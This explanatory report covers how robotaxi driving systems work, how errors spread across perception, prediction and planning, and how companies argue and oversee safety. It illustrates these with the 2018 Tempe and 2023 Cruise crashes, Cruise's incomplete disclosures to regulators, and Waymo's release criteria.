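# Robotaxis and other automated transport: how multistep driving systems are verified, overseen and regulated

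## How does a robotaxi turn a trip into driving decisions?

A robotaxi is a passenger vehicle for hire that drives on public roads with no human driver on board. The hardware and software that do the driving make up an automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo, the best-known robotaxi project, began at Google in 2009. It still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and now carries passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Smaller American rivals and several Chinese companies run similar services.

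A robotaxi carries out a trip as a long series of computations, each starting from the result of the one before. Much of the argument over robotaxi safety is about how outsiders can check the individual steps.

### Levels of automation and their limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving and also handles its own failures, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. A car's level depends on what its designers rely on a human to do, not on how well it drives, so a Level 2 car that goes a hundred miles without the driver touching the wheel is still Level 2.

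Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a company can't reach Level 4 safely just by improving a driver-assistance system, because human supervisors handle unusual situations that the software then never has to resolve alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since its competitor Tesla came to robotaxis from driver assistance.

A Level 4 ADS drives only within its operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would have no such limit. Companies often change the ODD, so a claim that a robotaxi is safe applies only to a particular map on a particular date. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion at the end of October across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego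 and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and the company then withdrew freeway trips across the country.

### One ride, step by step

The passenger enters a destination in an app, dispatch software assigns a vehicle, and the vehicle receives a route. SAE's definitions put this stage outside the driving task, because trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints are "strategic" functions. The driving task covers tactical functions, such as planning a lane change, and operational ones, such as turning the wheel. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Waymo's own safety argument, quotes these definitions.

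The route rarely changes after that, and all the steps below it run in a loop. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (Sung, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes this loop in a typical design of that time, built on the open-source driving software Autoware.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser and radar echoes, satellite signals | Raw data, about 100 megabytes a second | Cameras 30 times a second, lidar 10, position 100 |
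| Perception and localisation | Raw data and a stored map | A list of objects and the car's own position, about 5 megabytes a second | Object list 10 times a second |
| Tracking | The list of objects | The same objects followed over time | 10 times a second |
| Prediction | The tracked objects | Where each is likely to go, about 200 kilobytes a second | 10 times a second |
| Planning | Predictions, own position, route | A path and a speed | 10 times a second |
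| Control | The path and speed | Commands to steering, power and brakes | 100 times a second |

Companies have since replaced much of the software inside these steps, and some have merged steps, but the table is still a fair guide to the order of work. The data shrink about five-hundredfold between the sensors and the planner, the part that chooses a manoeuvre and the path and speed to carry it out. The planner in such a design works from a short list of objects with their positions and expected movements, not from camera pictures, so it cannot recover anything the earlier steps dropped. Commands must also go out at a fixed rate, every hundredth of a second, whether or not the earlier steps have finished, so when perception runs late the car acts on outdated information about the street.

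Waymo's newest vehicles carry 13 cameras, four lidars and radar, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis*. A lidar bounces laser light off objects to measure their distance and three-dimensional shape. Cameras detect colour and text, so the car relies on them to read traffic lights and signs. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. The car also stores a detailed map of the streets. Waymo treats the map as another input, one that frees the computers to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

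Next the software turns these returns into objects, such as a van or a cyclist, each with a position and a speed. In early systems, programmers decided what to record about each object, such as the type of vehicle and whether a turn signal was on. But Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list in advance the variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's network now learns its own description of each object from data.

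A second, slower network works alongside it, a vision-language model that handles images and text together and that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so a system that only measured free space would drive on, but the slower network supplies a signal to turn round or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow to control the car directly.

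The system has to predict what other people will do. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, represents the scene as an overhead image with about 60 layers, centred on its own vehicle. One layer might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, since people with phones walk differently. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once*, a network uses this image to predict several possible paths for every moving thing, each with a probability, up to about eight seconds ahead. It updates these predictions every tenth of a second. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle travels a little over 100 metres in eight seconds.

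The forecasts also depend on what the robotaxi does. Another driver may brake for a car that edges out but ignore one that waits. Zoox's engineers were therefore working on a two-way link in which the planner tests a possible move and gets a forecast of how other road users would respond.

The planner uses the forecasts to decide how the car will drive. Autoware's planner first picks a lane from the map, ignoring obstacles, then searches for a path around them, and finally sets a speed. Newer planners tend to generate several complete paths and select one. *DriveAnchor* (2026) describes a planner that runs on thousands of autonomous vehicles in dozens of cities. A trained network proposes six paths in about two milliseconds, and hand-written rules pick one.

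Waymo also uses a network to generate paths. A separate onboard validation layer then checks each one against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" but also describes it as AI-based, so it is more than a fixed set of rules. Tesla and the British company Wayve put more of the process into a single end-to-end model, a trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path without hand-built steps in between.

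Control then turns the path into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. Since no human can take the wheel, developers add backups for critical parts. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that normally share the work and can each take over if the other fails. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from Motional, a Hyundai-backed robotaxi developer, describes an emergency braking system that runs alongside the main software and has its own sensors and control hardware.

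Sometimes the software cannot interpret a situation, and the car sends a question to a person. This happens at no fixed rate, and most cycles of the loop do not include it. SAE distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere gives information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which that person directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo uses only remote assistance, according to Favarò and colleagues.

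One such exchange appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly replied "No". The automated driving system used the answer as an input to its own driving, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit.

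The ride normally ends with the car pulling over near the destination. It can also end early because a part has failed or conditions have moved outside the ODD. At Level 4, the ADS must then bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, rather than rely on a driver to take over as a Level 2 system does. Depending on the road, Motional's vehicles may slow under control and move to a safe place to stop. Which state carries the least risk depends on the surroundings, since a stop that is only annoying on a side street could be dangerous in a freeway lane.

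### Choices that nobody approves one by one

Software is usually called agentic when people give it a goal and it works out and carries out the steps on its own. A robotaxi fits this description closely. In its review of the year, Waymo (2025) reported over 14 million trips and 3.8 million hours of riding, or roughly 16 minutes a trip. Waymo doesn't give a planning rate, saying only that planning happens "within milliseconds". At the 2021 design's rate of ten plans a second, a 16-minute ride would involve close to ten thousand plans. The passenger approves the destination and the company approves the software version, but nobody approves the individual plans.

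Each plan also changes the situation from which the next one starts. If a car has pulled partly into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, its next plan has to start there, even if pulling out was a mistake. Driving is therefore multistep in a stronger sense than sorting ten thousand photographs, where each judgment is separate. People can test the system before a ride and study its records afterwards, but almost all of the checking during the ride has to be automatic.

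### Three meanings of "intent"

Engineers and regulators use "intent" to mean several different things. For example, a robotaxi might be taking a passenger to the railway station along a narrow street where a delivery van is double-parked with its hazard lights flashing. The robotaxi pulls out, draws level with the van, and stops.

The passenger wants to get to the station. The operator wants that too, along with an undamaged car, and the law requires care towards oncoming traffic. The intended task includes all of these aims, which can conflict. For example, a passenger who is late may want the car to pass another vehicle more boldly than the operator would allow.

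System intent is the goal and the interpretation of the scene that the ADS is acting on. The term refers to the labels, forecasts and chosen plan in the computer at that moment, and doesn't imply that the system has a mind. The software may have classed the van as a parked obstacle, and the car may be waiting for an oncoming cyclist to pass. Or the software may have classed the van as the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, and stopped the car as if it were in a second lane of that queue. The two cases look the same to someone on the pavement.

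The van's driver may be about to pull away, open a door into the gap, or spend ten minutes delivering a parcel upstairs. The ADS has no access to the driver's intentions, so it works from a forecast. Motional's engineers write that their system predicts the "likely intent" of the objects around it, by which they mean the intent of other road users.

Suppose the van drives off after ten seconds and the robotaxi continues to the station. The ride has gone well whether or not the robotaxi treated the van as part of a queue, and a record of positions and speeds may not show which it did. A good outcome is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the system was planning to do. On another day, with the van's driver upstairs, a robotaxi that treated the van as part of a queue could wait behind it until someone intervened.

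Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the real world. For example, one requirement might be that the car must pass any stationary vehicle with flashing hazard lights once the oncoming lane is clear. Engineers could verify this by simulating a thousand double-parked vans, and the car might pass them all correctly. Validation would reveal situations the requirement doesn't fit, such as a broken-down car at the front of a real queue, or a police car standing across the lane because the road is closed. If a test records only movement, a car that stops for the wrong reason can still pass the test.

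Companies do not always distinguish validation from verification. Motional quotes an international standard that defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. It then describes its own validation as confirming that the vehicle meets its high-level safety requirements, which is close to what stricter usage calls verification.

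### Who operates where in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles, according to the NTSB. In June, 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems were under recall, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Rivers found that Waymo's recall filings of November 2026 cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

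Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave a count of 14 cities in September. Waymo is guarded about how many cars each city has, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, passed on estimates by Bloomberg:

| Area | Waymo vehicles, September 2026 (estimate) | Service area, square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
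| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

Orlando and Houston had a little over 50 each, and San Antonio and Denver a few dozen.

The other American fleets are much smaller. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, opened to the public around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco that November, according to Tech Brew (2025). A recall report that NHTSA (2026) published in July lists 105 Zoox robotaxis. That was every robotaxi the company owned, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026). CBT News reported that Tesla was preparing in August to put employees in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals,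 on public roads in Austin before it took commercial riders. Motional's passenger service in Las Vegas was still supervised when the company published its 2026 assessment, but it planned to launch a driverless service that year.

The main operators in China are Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. By the end of 2025, all three were running cars with nobody at the wheel in Chinese cities. WeRide had also started driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi, the first such service in the Gulf. In Europe, Waymo announced on 25 August 2026 that it was coming to Munich. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists England, France, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the company's other planned markets.

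## How does a mistake at one step spread to the next?

Suppose a ride contains 200 decisions that matter, each is right 99.99% of the time, and a mistake in one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting all 200 right is 0.9999 to the 200th power, or about 98%, so about one ride in fifty contains at least one mistake. At Waymo's 2025 volume of 14 million trips, about 280,000 rides would contain a mistake.

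The result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If every plan counts, a 16-minute ride includes about ten thousand decisions, and the same accuracy gives only a 37% chance of a ride without a mistake. Getting back to 98% would require a planner that makes only one mistake in about 500,000 plans.

Most of these mistakes would be harmless, since a forecast that puts a cyclist half a metre too far to the left usually changes nothing. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the decisions as independent when they aren't, so the actual result can be worse or better than the calculated one.

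### Shared errors and caught errors

One early mistake can make several later steps go wrong. If perception labels a cyclist as a signpost, prediction forecasts no movement, and the planner picks a path that passes too close. Prediction and planning have both worked correctly, but from an incorrect description of the scene. A safety check that uses the same list of objects will approve the path too.

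Suppose the planner and the safety check each miss a hazard once in 10,000 times. If the misses are independent, both miss a hazard together once in 100 million times. But if the same wrong entry in the object list causes both misses, they happen together once in 10,000 times, and the check catches none of the planner's misses.

Shared errors also cluster in time, which can make test results look better than they should. If the average stays at one wrong decision in 10,000 but each false belief lasts for twenty decisions, the share of rides without a mistake rises from 98% to about 99.9%. But each bad ride now has about twenty wrong decisions in a row, and a tester who counted clean rides would think the system had improved.

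Later steps can also correct earlier mistakes. The loop runs again a tenth of a second later with new sensor data, so a pedestrian missing from one camera frame often appears in the next. A separate emergency brake may react to something the main software missed. If later steps corrected nine out of ten mistakes, a 200-decision ride would have a 99.8% chance of having no uncorrected mistakes.

Engineers can't combine the accuracy figures for separate steps into a figure for the whole ride unless they also know which errors occur together and which ones later steps catch. Improving one step may not improve the driving. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that planners that work out the car's own path and other people's movements together generally failed to make effective use of forecasts, however accurate.

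One remedy is for each step to pass on its uncertainty along with its output. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two systems in a simulator where the car's own moves affect what happens next. The system whose planner received the uncertainty from earlier steps handled complex scenes better. *UniTeD* (2026) goes further and combines perception and planning in a single process so that each can correct the other, but this probably leaves engineers with fewer separate steps to inspect.

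Another approach is to study the whole loop with errors included. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents what the car perceives as the real scene plus a random error, without modelling the network that produced the error. It covers missed objects and slightly inaccurate measurements, but doesn't focus on objects that the car detects in the right place and labels wrongly, which is roughly what happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

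### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe at about 44 mph, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

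| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
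| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planner draws a path round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the path round her no longer works, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; the car sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough that the system would have passed a test of detection alone. The failure began when the software labelled her. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been and had to predict her movement from the label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it had steadily labelled that person a pedestrian, and it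 never gave Herzberg that label.

The forecasts and the planner's response were reasonable given those inputs, but the inputs were wrong. A bicycle in a traffic lane, with no known history, is probably travelling along the lane. The planner had no reason to brake for something in the next lane, and its path at 1.5 seconds would have cleared a stationary object.

The car slowed a little during the last second and a half, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. A witness could easily have thought it was reacting to Herzberg.

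The hold on braking was a different kind of mistake, because the software did what its designers had specified. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. After the hold, the car would brake hard only if this could avoid the crash completely, not just to make the impact less severe. Verifying the software against this design would have revealed no fault. Validation should have included checking whether the design made sense with a person in the road.

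The design relied on the operator to step in but did not alert her when the hold began. She was looking down towards her phone from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it, on a route that Uber's test fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

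One check that could have stopped the error from spreading was to keep the record of an object's movement when its label changed. Uber made this change to its software after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but engineers who already know how a crash happened can tune a system to avoid it.

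The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its brake prevented a collision in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. Still, the Volvo brake did not depend on Uber's labels or tracks, whereas a check that used them could have gone wrong in the same way as the planner. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving.

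### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, one of its cars and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled.

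Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to establish what its car had done. Cruise (2024) published the review with many passages blacked out. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data was accurate or complete.

Up to this point, the Cruise car had correctly labelled and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its forecasts were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, not whether one would hit the other, so the car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

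The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It started braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. People take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Software can react faster. By Exponent's own stopping calculations, a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the collision, so a car that braked when the Nissan hit her should have had about two seconds to spare. Yet Exponent concluded, more cautiously, that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its calculations.

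The worst software failure came after the impact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that determined the car's response to a crash based on who or what was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would then pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

The subsystem located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The woman was lying face down, and the lidars used for this detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The set response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car halted 1.78 seconds after first touching her, and about a twentieth of a second later it moved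 off with her underneath.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But the lane's edge was mislabelled in the stored map, so the software rejected the spot and kept searching for another. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres) and reached 7.7 mph.

A check for mechanical faults finally stopped the car. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, apparently because of the woman under the car. The software treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop, which the car completed 8.8 seconds after first contact. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have driven up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over.

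In this case the planner carried out a pull-over correctly, but it was using false information about the impact and the lane. A correct map would probably have helped, and so would a rule that the car must account for whatever it has just hit before it moves again. Better labelling of the woman would not have helped, because the subsystem treated every object other than a vehicle the same way as a person. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and investigated before driving on.

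### A fallback is also a decision

The Cruise car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Such a manoeuvre still depends on the software working out what has happened, where people are and whether the car has reached a suitable place, so it isn't a safe default that works even when everything else has failed. The software's tracks of nearby objects break up during a crash, and people can end up where the sensors have poor coverage, so a fallback may start with worse information than the driving that came before it.

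NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a letter acknowledging the recall, warned that moving further after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. But stopping immediately has risks too. Cruise's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* covered unexpected braking that could cause a close-following vehicle to rear-end the car. Uber's hold on braking came from a similar concern. A fleet that stops all at once can also block city streets.

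Developers therefore have to match the fallback to the situation. Cruise graded malfunctions on a five-step scale, from faults that let a car finish its shift to ones that made it stop in its lane. If the software picks the wrong grade, the car can perform the resulting manoeuvre perfectly and still do harm. A test that supplies the crash type and checks only that the car pulls over neatly doesn't cover the software's ability to identify the crash type, which failed in San Francisco. A more useful test would simulate a person under the car and give the software the wrong point of impact.

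Ordinary driving is unlikely to expose such faults. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that this one could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the company should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. A clean record up to October 2023 would therefore have been very weak evidence that the fault was absent.

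### What Cruise told its regulators

The public knows these details of the sequence because Cruise eventually released them. On the night of the crash, police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise then held the rest of the evidence.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise did next, and Cruise published the firm's findings along with Exponent's. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and then answer questions. They did not mention the dragging at separate meetings that day with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued permits for the cars. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's movement as the "biggest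 issue candidly".

The presenter's internet connection kept failing. During the NHTSA meeting he also paused the video after the impact to take questions, and apparently forgot to restart it. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video that afternoon. DMV officials maintained that the video they saw had ended with the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full version, or tried to, but an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The DMV received its own copy on 13 October.

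Federal crash-reporting rules required a written account that included events after the collision. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the third included it only after General Motors pressed Cruise to add it. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, while its senior communications staff knew this was untrue.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. This conclusion calls for some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. Some interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting had been relieved that officials missed the dragging. Smith (2024), in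 *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out General Motors' entirely.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise took its driverless fleet off the road two days later, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By then, the agencies investigating Cruise included the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

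Cruise had described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different cars or dates. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was still on public roads. The agency quoted Cruise's assurance that the repaired software would have kept the car still that night, but quoted no other source on this point.

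## How do developers argue that a driverless car is safe enough to release?

Cruise's fault was so rare that a car could have it and still have a clean driving record, so a company needs a better reason for putting a car on the road. Several developers give their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries used safety cases first, often after a disaster. Uber published an outline of one in July 2019, sixteen months after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Aurora (2021), which develops driverless trucks, later published its own.

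### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts from one top claim, such as "this robotaxi service is acceptably safe in central Phoenix at up to 45 mph". The developer splits this into narrower claims about the sensors, the driving and the staff, and keeps splitting until each claim is small enough to check. At each split, the developer gives an argument for why the narrower claims, if true, are enough to establish the broader one. The developer then supports the smallest claims with evidence such as test results, driving logs and training records.

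Engineers often draw all this as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The drawing makes missing branches easier to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation does little to help engineers judge whether the evidence is good enough.

Developers of driver-assistance systems could often make the case for safety by collecting the documents that engineering standards required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this no longer works for automated driving, and that developers must explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

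A safety case applies only to the conditions it was written for. Waymo lists these as the vehicle, the way the company operates it, the ODD and the size of the fleet. If one of them changes, the company has to re-examine the case. For example, a failure rate that seems tolerable in a hundred cars may not be in four thousand. The case also stops being valid if events on the road contradict one of its claims, even if the car has not changed.

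### One branch, from claim to doubt

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle responds safely to emergency vehicles in an ODD covering one city's streets, day and night, in dry weather or light rain. That is too broad to test directly. The developer might split it like this:

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices an approaching emergency vehicle in time | Past drives; test-track runs with real sirens and lights | Sirens echo between tall buildings, and some police cars are unmarked |
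| The car gives way without blocking the vehicle's path | Simulated encounters; fleet logs | Real drivers may scatter in ways the simulation leaves out |
| The car stays out of an active emergency scene | Staged scenes with hoses, cones and smoke | A real scene may look unlike any staged one |
| Responders can get the car moved or shut down | Training records; drills; call response times | The crew that arrives may not have had the training |

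The argument is that a car is safe around emergency vehicles if it does the first three things and responders can deal with it when it fails. This assumes that the list is complete, but none of the four claims covers a police officer on foot waving traffic away from a burst water main.

A flawless test record can be weaker evidence than it looks. If a car handles 300 separate encounters with emergency vehicles without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that met a thousand emergency vehicles a week would fail about ten times a week.

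Evidence supports parts of such a branch. Waymo (2024) reported that it had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies, and that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had found its first-responder programme in line with industry guidelines. This supports the fourth claim but is almost irrelevant to whether the car notices a fire engine. The third claim has already failed at another company, Zoox, which recalled its entire fleet in July 2026 after one of its Las Vegas robotaxis missed thick smoke and entered the site of an ongoing fire, according to The Next Web.

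### How Waymo decides

Waymo's top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Waymo uses the definition from the international standard ISO 26262, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The claim therefore allows for some injuries, and how many depends on a public consensus that nobody has yet turned into a number.

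In 2023, Favarò and colleagues divided the possible sources of harm into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the platform itself, for example a sensor layout that leaves a blind spot. Behavioural hazards come from the driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, for example when someone with bad intentions gets into a car. The layers overlap. When the remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer about the school bus, an operational mistake led to a behavioural one.

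Waymo then applies twelve criteria to each candidate release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve. The grouping below is only for convenience.

| Group | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and verified the fixes |
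| | 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each known weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| | 3. Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks, and how much risk the others carry |
| Driving | 4. Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver when another road user creates the danger |
| | 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
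| | 6. Impeded progress | How often and for how long the car stops improperly, crawls or gets stranded |
| | 7. Rules of the road | Scores in traffic-law scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules |
| | 8. Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | 9. High severity | How the car performs where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
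| Known problems and live service | 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| | 11. Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed the remaining risks above "very low" and resolved them on time |
| | 12. Field safety | Whether staff spot new risks in the running fleet and act on them, if necessary by suspending service |

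Waymo needs this many criteria because each has gaps. Collision avoidance testing, for instance, covers only conflicts that other people start while the car is working normally, so it misses conflicts that the car starts and cases where a sensor has failed. A fleet could also have a low average collision rate and still drive past every stopped school bus, so Waymo combines averages with judgments of single events.

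The six driving criteria mostly measure what the car does and the results. A car that mistook a double-parked van for a queue might do well on most of them, and the impeded progress criterion would reveal the mistake only if the car waited too long. The tenth criterion comes closer to assessing system intent, because engineers trace each bug to its root cause, but they can do this only after someone notices the bug.

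Each method has an owner within the company, who proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. Waymo fixes the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that is about to miss them. But the Safety Board both approves the targets and decides whether the release has met them.

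The board can also approve a release with limits, such as leaving dense fog out of the ODD, starting with part of the fleet, capping total mileage or allowing more miles in one city than in another. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. This flexibility is sensible when evidence is mixed, but it means that an outsider who knew all twelve scores could not work out whether Waymo would release the software.

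The safety case is a separate document meant to show that the whole procedure is sound, and each criterion becomes a branch of the argument. Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. As precautions, Waymo had certified safety experts who hadn't developed or run the methods write the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These steps probably help, but everyone involved works for the company.

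### Zoox puts a number on risk

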